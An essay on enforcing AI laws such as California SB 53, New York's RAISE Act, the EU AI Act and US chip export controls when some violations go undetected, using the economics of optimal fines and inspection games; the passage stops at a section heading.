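# Designing AI rules on the assumption that some violations go undetected

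## The problem and the AI rules it concerns

Some people and companies bound by a rule will break it, and the authority enforcing it will detect only some of the violations. Tax offices, environmental agencies and arms inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades, and it now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too. Lawmakers in New York, California, Illinois and the European Union have placed binding duties on companies that build, sell or use AI systems, and the US government restricts where companies may sell the chips that run them. Anyone who writes or enforces such a rule has to estimate how many violations will occur, how many will be detected, and how many can go undetected before the rule fails at its purpose.

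### What a count of violations can show

The starting point is an identity:

violations observed = violations committed × detection probability

Violations committed are all the breaches in a given period, detected or not. The detection probability is the chance that the enforcer discovers a given violation within a stated time. The number committed is the observed count divided by the detection probability. Suppose an agency oversees 200 companies and in one year finds that 10 of them each broke a rule once.

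| Detection probability over the year | Violations observed | Violations committed | Never discovered | Share of the 200 companies in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5% |
| 33% | 10 | about 30 | about 20 | 15% |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 90 | 50% |

The agency's annual report would show the same figure in all three cases. A low count may mean good compliance or poor detection. Trends are ambiguous too. If the agency finds 20 violators the next year, either violations doubled or the inspectors got better at finding them.

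The identity holds only on average, so when violations are few, the number found also depends on luck. If companies commit 10 violations in a year and each has a 10% chance of being discovered, the agency has about a 35% chance of finding none. If each has a 33% chance of being discovered, the chance of finding none falls below 2%. An empty record is therefore decent evidence of compliance only when detection is good.

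The chance of detection also depends on the period measured. An agency that has an independent 10% chance each year of finding a continuing violation has about a 41% chance of finding it within five years.

The violation rate is the share of regulated parties, or of regulated acts, that break a rule in a given period. The choice can change the figure greatly, because an employer that fails to notify 1,000 job applicants is one violator with 1,000 violations. The residual violation rate is the rate that remains when enforcement works as designed, and it is rarely zero. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability that it is imposed. That probability is lower than the probability of detection, because a prosecutor still has to bring a case and win it. If a violation has a 10% chance of being discovered, and discovery leads to a fine half the time, the expected penalty from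 a $1 million fine is $50,000.

### Evasion, negligence and disagreement

Noncompliance comes in three kinds. Deliberate evasion means knowingly breaking a rule, as when a reseller ships restricted chips through a shell company with false papers, or a developer publishes a statement about its model's dangers that its managers know is untrue. Negligence means failing to take care, as when an employer lets the yearly audit of its hiring software lapse because nobody was in charge of renewing it. Disagreement arises when a rule is vague and the company and the enforcer read it in different but defensible ways.

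Some kinds of violation are easier for inspectors to find than others, which distorts an agency's records. Suppose an agency has 10 cases, nine of them negligent violations and one deliberate. If inspectors catch half of all negligent violations but only 5% of deliberate ones, because evaders hide what they do, then companies committed 18 negligent violations and 20 deliberate ones. Deliberate violations make up a tenth of the agency's cases but more than half of the real total.

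Violations with different causes call for different remedies. A larger fine may deter a company that weighs the gain from cheating against the risk. It does less for a company that does not know its audit has lapsed, where a reminder could be enough. A company that has honestly misread a clause needs guidance. Existing laws make some of these distinctions. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. US export law allows civil penalties without proof of intent, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the exporter acted willfully.

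When a rule is vague, the number of violations is uncertain. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and the developer's own published policy describes how it decides when a modification is large enough. Two companies could set different thresholds and both comply. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi (2026) says that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed these policies must be. New York's version of the law is worded slightly more strictly and requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

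Some of this looseness is intended. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But the looseness makes it harder for an enforcer to determine the violation rate, even with full access to a company's files.

### The rules

Six sets of rules cover most of the relevant situations, from a city ordinance on hiring software to national controls on chips. The three state laws share most of their wording. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both compare them in detail. The table shows the rules as of December 2026. A FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation, and the total number used to train a model is a rough measure of its power.

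| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | In force since January 1, 2026 |
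| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Much the same, with faster incident reports and a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
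| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU; extra duties generally above 10^25 FLOPs | Documentation; for the most powerful models also risk assessment, mitigation, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
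| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | $500 for a first violation, up to $1,500 for each later one | City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Enforced since July 2023 |
| US export controls on AI chips | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the listed chips | A license for shipments to China and other restricted destinations | Civil: about $375,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security; Justice Department for crimes | Since October 2022, revised several times |

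The first four rows concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The three states use the same thresholds, while the EU's extra duties generally begin at a tenth of the states' computing threshold. California's 10^26 threshold includes computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run, according to the text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework that a large developer must publish covers, among other things, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its models from theft. A developer that doesn't follow its published framework violates the law.

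The penalty clause in SB 53 applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no report with a new model violates the statute but faces no fine under that clause. The Act also gives no state body the power to inspect developers. California learns of violations from what developers publish or file, from incident reports, and from employees, whom the Act protects if they come forward.

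Illinois goes furthest toward outside checking. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may still restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to work on its premises. METR points out that the auditor reports on whether the company did what the Act requires, not on whether its models are safe. Such an audit should make a missing document or a skipped step more likely to be detected, but may do little to catch a risk assessment that is complete and wrong.

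In Europe, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet the Act's requirements. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they comply, which leaves more room for dispute about what counts as compliance. The AI Office can exempt a model above the computing threshold or include one below it.

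Local Law 144 has the smallest fines, but each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a full year of daily use could cost almost $550,000, before any penalties for missing notices. The law applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other criterion, or override a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that gives a tool's score slightly less weight than an interview can therefore argue that the law does not apply to it.

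### How high the ceilings are, and what may change

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws set higher maximum penalties. Amendments to California's SB 53 lowered its maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's legislature first approved maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and the 2026 amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk. Illinois adopted the same lower figures in July.

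None of the state maximum penalties rises with the size of the company. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum for one violation is $1 million in California, or 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum is $600 million. Maximum civil penalties under the export rules rise with the value of the transaction, so an illegal shipment worth $100 million can bring a penalty of up to $200 million. The total penalty also depends on how many violations a prosecutor can charge, and SB 53 has no rule for counting a failure that lasts for months. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a company that operates without a disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could treat as a fee for operating without one.

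Further changes are likely. In the autumn of 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) groups California with Connecticut and Virginia on AI auditing. On November 18 the Governor of California went further, recommending state-set safety standards, mandatory outside testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), though these recommendations are not yet law. Congress could also override state AI laws. A Senate draft described in September in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would do so, and would let the federal government block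 unsafe models.

### Ordinary harms and catastrophes

How many undetected violations are tolerable under a rule depends on how much harm one violation can do. An ordinary-harm rule, such as Local Law 144, covers harms that are limited, repeated and can be compensated. If an employer uses a biased screening tool without an audit, some applicants lose a fair chance at a job. The injury is real, but a court can award damages, the employer can replace the tool, and an agency that discovers the problem two years late can still remedy much of the harm. Total harm is roughly proportional to the number of violations, so halving the violation rate removes about half the harm.

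A catastrophic-risk rule covers acts that could cause mass death or irreversible damage even if committed only once. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. If a developer promised in its framework to block help with biological weapons and then quietly dropped the safeguard, that one violation could lead to a catastrophe, and detecting it afterwards would not undo the harm. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, a thousandth of the Act's threshold for catastrophic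 property damage.

The boundary can fall between rules in the same statute as well as between statutes. A developer that publishes its framework a week late has violated the same Act as one that abandons its safeguards, though the delay by itself endangers nobody. Chip controls fit neither description neatly, because the harm depends on how many smuggled processors one developer accumulates. A single processor makes almost no difference to what a foreign developer can build, but tens of thousands could train a frontier model.

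## Economic theory: how large a penalty must be when few violations are caught

In the economic theory of enforcement, a company weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against the gain. The lower the chance of detection, the larger the penalty has to be to deter violations. Jeremy Bentham made this point in the eighteenth century, but economists largely neglected the subject until Gary Becker published a formal model in 1968.

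### Becker's model

In the essay, which reappeared in a later collection, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished?" The model assumes that a person commits an offense when it offers a higher expected utility than any other use of the same time and resources. For someone who gains Y from the offense and pays a fine f with probability p, expected utility is

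EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value that the person places on a given sum of money. A risk-neutral company treats a 25% chance of losing $4 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. For such a company the formula reduces to Y − pf, so it breaks the rule whenever its gain exceeds the expected penalty.

The government chooses p and f to minimize the total loss to society, which is the harm from offenses, minus the gains to offenders, plus the cost of police, courts and punishment. Raising p takes more inspectors and prosecutors. At some point, another inspector would cost society more than the violations that inspector would prevent, so the government stops hiring and accepts the remaining violations.

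### Harm divided by the probability of detection

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, find that when the probability of detection is fixed, the optimal fine is h/p, where h is the harm a violation causes and p is the probability that the enforcer detects it. If the harm is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 25%, the fine is $4,000 and the expected fine is $1,000, equal to the harm. A risk-neutral company then breaks the rule only if it gains more than the harm it causes others.

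The penalty multiplier, 1/p, is 4 when the enforcer detects a quarter of violations, 10 when it detects a tenth and 100 when it detects 1%. When p is low, a small error in estimating it therefore changes the fine substantially. If the true figure is 1% and the legislature assumes 3%, it sets the fine at a third of the correct amount.

If a violation does harm h, is detected with probability p, and leads to a penalty in only a fraction q of detected cases, the fine should be h/(pq). With 25% detection and 50% success in court, the fine should be eight times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, also add the government's cost of imposing the fine. In their example, a polluter does $10,000 of damage, has a 50% chance of being detected, and costs the state $3,000 to fine. The optimal fine is $23,000, which is the damage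 divided by the chance of detection ($20,000) plus the $3,000 cost.

### Fines based on harm and fines based on gain

A fine lower than h/p, the harm divided by the probability of detection, is often enough to deter a company. The expected penalty only has to exceed what the company gains by breaking the rule, so the fine must exceed g/p, where g is the gain. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $700 precaution that would prevent $1,000 of harm. At a 25% chance of detection, any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution cheaper than the expected penalty, although h/p is $4,000. The minimum fine g/p is lower than h/p whenever a violation does more harm than it earns for the violator.

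A fine of h/p, the harm divided by the probability of detection, works like a price. It suits activities that are sometimes worth the harm they do, such as industrial pollution, and authorities that can measure the harm but not each company's gain. It is unsuitable when the legislature has decided to ban an activity entirely, such as shipping restricted chips without a license. The fine must then exceed g/p, the gain divided by the probability of detection, for the company with the most to gain, even if that is more than h/p. This requires the enforcer to estimate the gain, which the company knows better than the enforcer does.

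When compliance is cheap, modest fines can deter violations even if few are caught. Suppose the yearly bias audit that New York City requires for hiring software costs an employer $20,000. If the city fined every violator it found for a full year, almost $550,000, a 4% chance of detection would make the audit cheaper than the expected fine.

### Why the optimum leaves some violations undeterred

When the fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection (h/p), a company whose gain exceeds the harm breaks the rule and pays the fine if caught, and the model counts this as a good outcome. A government can spend less on detection by raising the fine. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection has the same expected value as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance, but needs fewer inspectors. A government that follows this logic sets the fine at the most that violators can pay and then chooses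 how much detection to buy. Polinsky and Shavell show that, because detection is expensive, the best choice leaves the expected fine below the harm, so some companies whose gain is less than the harm also break the rule.

Suppose a violation does $2 million of harm and the largest fine that companies can pay is $10 million. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine equals the harm. If the agency cuts detection to 19%, the expected fine falls to $1.9 million, and companies that would gain between $1.9 million and $2 million start to violate. If there are five of them, each does $2 million of harm but gains at least $1.9 million, so the total net loss is at most $500,000. If the cut saves $1 million in inspections, society is better off.

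The calculation depends on counting the violators' gains as a benefit to society. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), Stigler doubted that society places any positive value on what a murderer or arsonist gains from the crime. If the gains don't count, the same five violations cost $10 million and cutting inspections is a mistake. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, accept that leaving out the gains would justify greater deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. Stigler still thought complete enforcement would cost too much for most laws, and took the goal to be as much compliance as society believes it can afford.

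For AI rules, whether to count a violator's profit as a benefit matters most for ordinary harms. A developer's profit from dropping a safeguard against biological weapons is tiny compared with the harm from an attack, so the case for strong deterrence is the same either way.

### Three penalties for AI companies

The calculations below cover only fines and assume a risk-neutral company. The 25% detection probability is illustrative, since measured probabilities vary widely by type of offense.

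| Penalty | Amount | Expected fine at p = 0.25 | Expected fine at p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 maximum for one violation | $1 million | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| EU maximum for a firm with $30 billion in turnover | $900 million | $225 million | $90 million |
| US penalty on Applied Materials | $252 million | $63 million | $25 million |

Suppose a developer gains $100 million by releasing a model a month early and skipping tests that it promised in its published framework. Even if detection and punishment were certain, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 would take only 1% of the gain. At a 25% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to make the early release unprofitable. If a prosecutor charged three violations, such as the skipped tests, an incomplete report and a false statement about compliance, the maximum penalties would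 total only $3 million.

The $10 million maximum in an earlier version of SB 53 would also have been too low. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. That would have offset the gain from early release only if detection were certain.

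In practice, detection is far from certain because the Act provides for no inspections. Developers risk more than fines, however. In late September 2026 the Attorney General served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). An investigation can expose internal documents and worry customers, which a large developer may fear more than a $1 million fine.

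The European maximum fine for a firm with $30 billion in worldwide turnover is $900 million. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected fine is $225 million, more than twice the $100 million gain from early release. The fine remains sufficient until the chance of detection drops to about 11%. This assumes that the European Commission imposes the maximum. If it imposed a third of that, the expected fine at a 25% chance of detection would be $75 million, and early release would be profitable.

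Turnover can also be a poor guide to how much a developer could gain from a violation. At p = 0.25, the expected maximum fine is 0.75% of turnover, less than three days' sales. A young developer with $200 million in turnover faces the alternative maximum of €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only $6 million. Its expected fine is under €4 million, while an early release that impresses investors could raise the company's value by far more.

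In 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials, an American manufacturer of chipmaking equipment, sent machines through its Korean subsidiary to a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist without the required license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) puts the value of the shipments at about $126 million and the penalty at twice that, the most the law allows. If the chance of detection were 25%, the expected fine would be $63 million, or half the value of the shipments.

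Whether that would deter a seller depends on its profit margin. When the fine is twice the value of the sale, an illegal sale is profitable on average if the margin exceeds 2p. At p = 0.25, the margin must exceed 50%, so an equipment maker that earns 30% would lose money on average. At p = 0.10, the same company would profit, because the margin only has to exceed 20%. Delay weakens the fine further. Applied Materials paid about four years after the shipments, and to a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year, $252 million in four years is worth about $172 million today.

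The penalty was also unusually high. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* notes that most of the bureau's settlements are for less than the maximum. In 2024, GlobalFoundries, another American chip company, paid $500,000 for shipping $17.1 million worth of wafers to a blacklisted Chinese company, Supply Chain Dive reported. That is about 3% of the shipments' value, though GlobalFoundries had reported them itself, which usually lowers the penalty. Over the 12 months to May 2026, the bureau announced almost $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent to China, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Applied Materials alone accounts for 60% of that total. An exporter judging by the typical case would expect a far smaller fine.

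None of the three maximums follows the h/p rule. The export maximum tracks the violator's gain most closely, because it rises with the value of the deal. But it has no fixed relation to the harm, since the damage to national security depends on what the buyer does with the shipment.

### Companies that cannot pay

The h/p rule works only if the violator can pay the fine. In a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell analyzed what happens when it cannot. A company with $50 million in assets loses no more from a $5 billion judgment than from a $50 million one, so it has too little reason to take care. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

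In Polinsky and Shavell's 1990 model, leaving aside the cost of imposing fines, a company with wealth w and a probability p of being caught can be fully deterred only from harms of up to p × w. A developer that could pay $30 billion and faces a 25% chance of detection has adequate incentives for harms up to $7.5 billion. An AI catastrophe could do much more damage. If a life is worth $10 million, one that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion in harm, far more than any developer could pay.

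One remedy is to fine the dangerous act without waiting for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of* that such a fine can be much smaller, because it has to match only the expected harm. If dropping a safeguard adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $1 billion and the right fine at p = 0.25 is $4 billion. The largest developers could pay that. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both penalize acts this way, though their maximum fines are well below $4 billion for the companies in these examples. The method's weakness is that it depends on estimating the risk correctly. If the true added risk is 1 in 100, the fine should be $400 billion, which is again more than most companies could pay. Authorities can also threaten a company that has few assets with a nonmonetary penalty, such as suspending its license.

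### Weil's proposal for near-catastrophes

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages after an accident that could easily have been far worse, in an amount large enough to reflect the catastrophic risk the developer took. Courts can't make a developer pay full damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the courts themselves, so the developer would pay for the risk after a smaller accident, while it still has the money.

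Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 10% chance of a near miss that does $10 million in damage. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. Near misses happen one time in ten, so a court would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages after each one to make the developer bear the full expected cost.

One objection is that a court would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and expert witnesses for the two sides could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. American law also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and the multiple in this example is 100. Courts have traditionally required malice or recklessness as well, a requirement that Weil would relax.

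Weil's proposal also works only if near misses happen before catastrophes and somebody finds out about them. If near misses had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the award in the example would have to be $100 billion, which many developers could not pay. If a catastrophe came without warning, there would be no earlier case to bring. A developer that expects a $1 billion award also has a strong reason to hide its near misses, which are the events regulators most need to study. The proposal is therefore most useful for failures that often cause small, visible accidents, such as an AI agent damaging outside computer systems, and does little about rare, sudden failures.

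### Large penalties for small breaches

Becker's reasoning favors the highest possible fine for every offense, because high fines can deter violations with fewer inspectors. Stigler objected that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Penalties that rise with the severity of the offense give offenders a reason to choose the smaller one, an effect economists call marginal deterrence.

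Suppose California raised the SB 53 maximum to $1 billion and the Attorney General sought the full amount for every breach. A developer that had missed the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident would owe as much for a late report as for no report, so it would have a reason not to report at all. A developer that had skipped one promised test could save money by skipping the others without risking further punishment. The current Act avoids this in principle, because the penalty must depend on the severity of the violation, according to the text in AGORA. But the maximum penalty is $1 million, so the worst violation can cost at most $1 million more than the mildest.

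Marginal deterrence requires penalties to rise with harm, but Polinsky and Shavell note that if they rise steeply, those for small breaches may have to be so low that they deter nobody. An agency could instead make serious violations easier to detect, for example by having inspectors spend most of their time checking whether safeguards work and very little checking whether documents arrived on time.

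### Enforcers' mistakes

Enforcers sometimes clear violators and penalize companies that complied. Let εA be the chance that an enforcer wrongly clears a violator it has investigated, and εC the chance that it wrongly penalizes a compliant company it has investigated. If p is the chance of an investigation in either case, a company breaks the rule when

g > (1 − εA − εC) × p × f

Polinsky and Shavell explain that deterrence weakens when an enforcer clears violators and also when it penalizes compliant companies, because wrongful penalties reduce the advantage of complying. With the European maximum of $900 million and a 25% chance of investigation, an enforcer that made no mistakes would create a deterrent of $225 million. If it clears 20% of the violators it investigates and penalizes 10% of the compliant companies, a violator faces an expected fine of $180 million and a compliant company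 faces one of $22.5 million. The deterrent is the difference between the two, $157.5 million.

Compliant companies may respond to very large penalties by taking excessive precautions or abandoning useful activities. Block and Sidak used this argument in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence* to oppose combining enormous penalties for price fixing with a minimal chance of enforcement, since prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake legitimate competition for collusion. Vague AI rules make similar mistakes more likely. If a developer can't tell whether an update makes its model "substantially modified" under SB 53, the threat of a very large fine might lead it to delay an update that would make the model safer.

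Larger fines also give violators more reason to hide what they do. If doubling a fine leads companies to hide enough evidence to cut the chance of detection from 25% to 10%, the expected fine falls by a fifth.

### Managers who do not pay the company's fine

The model treats a company as a single decision-maker, but managers decide whether to break a rule and shareholders bear most of the fine. Suppose an executive will receive a $5 million bonus if an AI model ships this quarter. Shipping on time means skipping a required test, which carries a 25% chance of a $900 million fine for the company. If discovery would also cost the executive a job worth $8 million, the executive's expected loss is $2 million. That is less than the bonus, so the executive expects to gain by breaking the rule even though the company's expected fine is $225 million.

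A large fine gives a well-run company a reason to try to prevent this through its pay and disciplinary policies. The employees and senior executives responsible for the Applied Materials shipments no longer work there, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. But a company can take only a limited amount from an employee. Most export cases also take years to develop, according to a lawyer quoted by Gerut, and by then a manager may have left with the bonus.

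The civil penalties in SB 53 fall only on the developer, so raising them would influence the person who decides to skip a test only as far as the developer passes the pressure on. Personal penalties, such as the prison sentences in US export law, act on that person more directly.

### Certainty and severity

In Becker's model, doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect on a risk-neutral company as doubling the fine. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally believed that a change in the probability of punishment had more effect than a change in its severity. In the model, this is true only of offenders who like taking risks.

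Later research supports the judges. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in his 2013 review of the evidence, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Making long prison sentences longer appears to add little deterrence. People may give too little weight to losses that are distant and unlikely, however large they are.

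Most of this research concerns policing and prison, so it applies only loosely to companies. A company with lawyers and accountants may come closer to the calculating offender Becker assumed. But its managers are individuals, often with short horizons, and they respond to how likely they think they are to be caught. A fine that no regulator has yet imposed may not affect their decisions much.

Suppose an agency can choose between a $20 million fine with a 5% chance of detection and a $5 million fine with a 20% chance. The expected fine is $1 million either way, and the first option costs less to run. Nagin's findings suggest that the second would prevent more violations. It would also let the agency stop more of those that still occur. If 100 companies break the rule, the agency would find about 5 of them under the first option and about 20 under the second. When the violation is a missing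 safeguard on a dangerous model, finding those extra 15 companies could matter more than any fine they pay.

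## Game theory: why some firms keep violating under inspection

Becker's model treats the probability of detection as a number that the government sets. In practice, inspectors decide where to look, and they have little reason to look where everybody complies. In an inspection game, an inspector chooses whether to check and a company chooses whether to violate, each anticipating the other's choice. In the simplest version, there are always some companies that violate, and a larger fine does not change how many.

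### The simplest inspection game

A company that violates gains g but pays a fine F if an inspector checks. Each inspection costs the inspector c, and catching a violator gives the inspector a benefit b, such as public credit or the satisfaction of preventing harm. F exceeds g, and b exceeds c.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Company violates | Company: g − F. Inspector: b − c | Company: g. Inspector: 0 |
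| Company complies | Company: 0. Inspector: −c | Company: 0. Inspector: 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the company complies. The inspector then spends c on each inspection without finding violations, so it stops checking. The company starts violating, and the inspector resumes. The game has only a mixed equilibrium, in which inspectors check some of the time, some companies violate, and each side is indifferent between its two options. A company is indifferent when its gain from violating equals the expected fine, g = pF, so the inspection probability is p = g/F. The inspector is indifferent when the average benefit of an inspection equals its cost, vb = c, so the violation rate is v = c/b.

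If an inspection costs c = 1 and catching a violation is worth b = 20 to the inspector, 5% of companies violate. If the rate fell to 3%, inspections would cost more than they returned, so the inspector would do fewer of them and violating would become profitable again.

The fine F does not appear in the formula for the violation rate. Suppose 200 companies could each gain $2 million from a violation, the fine is $10 million, and the agency inspects 20% of them. Ten companies violate, and on average the agency catches two and misses eight. If the legislature doubles the fine, the agency needs to inspect only 10%. Ten companies still violate, but on average the agency now catches one and misses nine. The agency records half as many violations as before, which a legislator could easily take as proof that the larger fine works.

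Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, gave an early version of this result for criminals and police. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which calls it the "paradox of penalties", finds the same pattern in a game between an AI "solver" and an auditor, where a larger penalty for the solver reduces auditing and leaves the solver's behavior unchanged. But the result is fragile. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split the payoffs in Tsebelis's game into their components, took values for them from empirical studies, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending.

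The effect of a larger fine depends largely on whether inspectors cut back when violations become rarer. If the law or a fixed budget keeps the agency at 40 inspections a year, a larger fine deters more companies, as in Becker's model. The paradox applies to an agency that can move its staff elsewhere and judges itself by how many violations it catches.

Real companies also differ in how much they gain from violating. The violation rate is still c/b, because the inspector's calculation has not changed, but the violators are now the companies with the most to gain. In a race to release AI models, those could be the companies under the greatest pressure to skip safety tests.

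Cheaper inspections reduce violations: halving the inspection cost, c, cuts the violation rate in the example to 2.5%. Raising b, the inspector's gain from catching a violation, also lowers the rate. If an inspection costs $1 million and catches a missing safeguard with an expected harm of $1 billion, an inspector who counted all of that harm would keep inspecting until only 0.1% of companies violated. An inspector who gains little from a catch would stop at a much higher violation rate.

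Violations are more common when inspections can miss them. If an inspection finds an existing violation only half the time, an inspector needs twice as many violators to justify the cost of inspecting, so the violation rate doubles to 10%. If the fine is smaller than the gain from violating, as in the example of early release under SB 53, there is no mixed equilibrium, and every company that cares only about fines violates.

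### Committing to an inspection rate

The agency can do better if it can announce an inspection rate in advance and keep to it. In the example with a $10 million fine, an agency that inspects slightly more than 20% of companies makes violating unprofitable, so every company complies. The agency does about as much work as before, and the violation rate falls from 5% to zero.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this "leadership". Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that under reasonable assumptions it leads to legal behavior even when inspections can raise false alarms. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to use over time. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections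 remain. An agency should therefore keep companies from learning that it has used up its inspections for the year.

Commitment helps only if the agency wants compliance more than it wants to catch violators. In the example, an agency that benefits only from catching violators would do best to announce a rate just below 20%, so that every company violates. At 19%, it would gain an average of 3.6 times the cost of an inspection per company, whereas with full compliance it would lose 0.2 times that cost.

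Real agencies find it hard to commit to an inspection rate because successful inspections look wasteful. Once every company complies, each inspection costs money and finds nothing, so a legislature looking for savings will want to cut the budget. A statute can remove that temptation by fixing how often checks happen, as Illinois and New York City do with yearly audits, though a careless audit could still miss most violations. California has no inspection rate under SB 53.

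Companies also have to believe the announcement. In the model in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a company does not know whether the agency can carry out audits, and each period without an audit is evidence that it cannot. Suppose a working agency has a 20% chance of auditing each company every year, one with little capacity has a 2% chance, and a company starts out 70% confident that the agency works. The company expects about a 15% chance of an audit in the coming year. After six years without one, it expects about 9%. If violating is profitable when the chance of an audit is below 10%, the company now violates, even though a working agency would leave about a quarter of companies unaudited for six years by chance. Publishing the total number of audits each year would help, because companies could then see that the agency was auditing others.

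A regulator may not always need to make a formal commitment. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) shows that a forward-looking inspector does as well as one that can commit when it faces a population of short-run offenders who are only partly rational. Employers using hiring software may resemble that population. Frontier developers are few and well advised, and they deal with the same regulators for years, so the result applies less well to them.

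### Companies that redesign the violation

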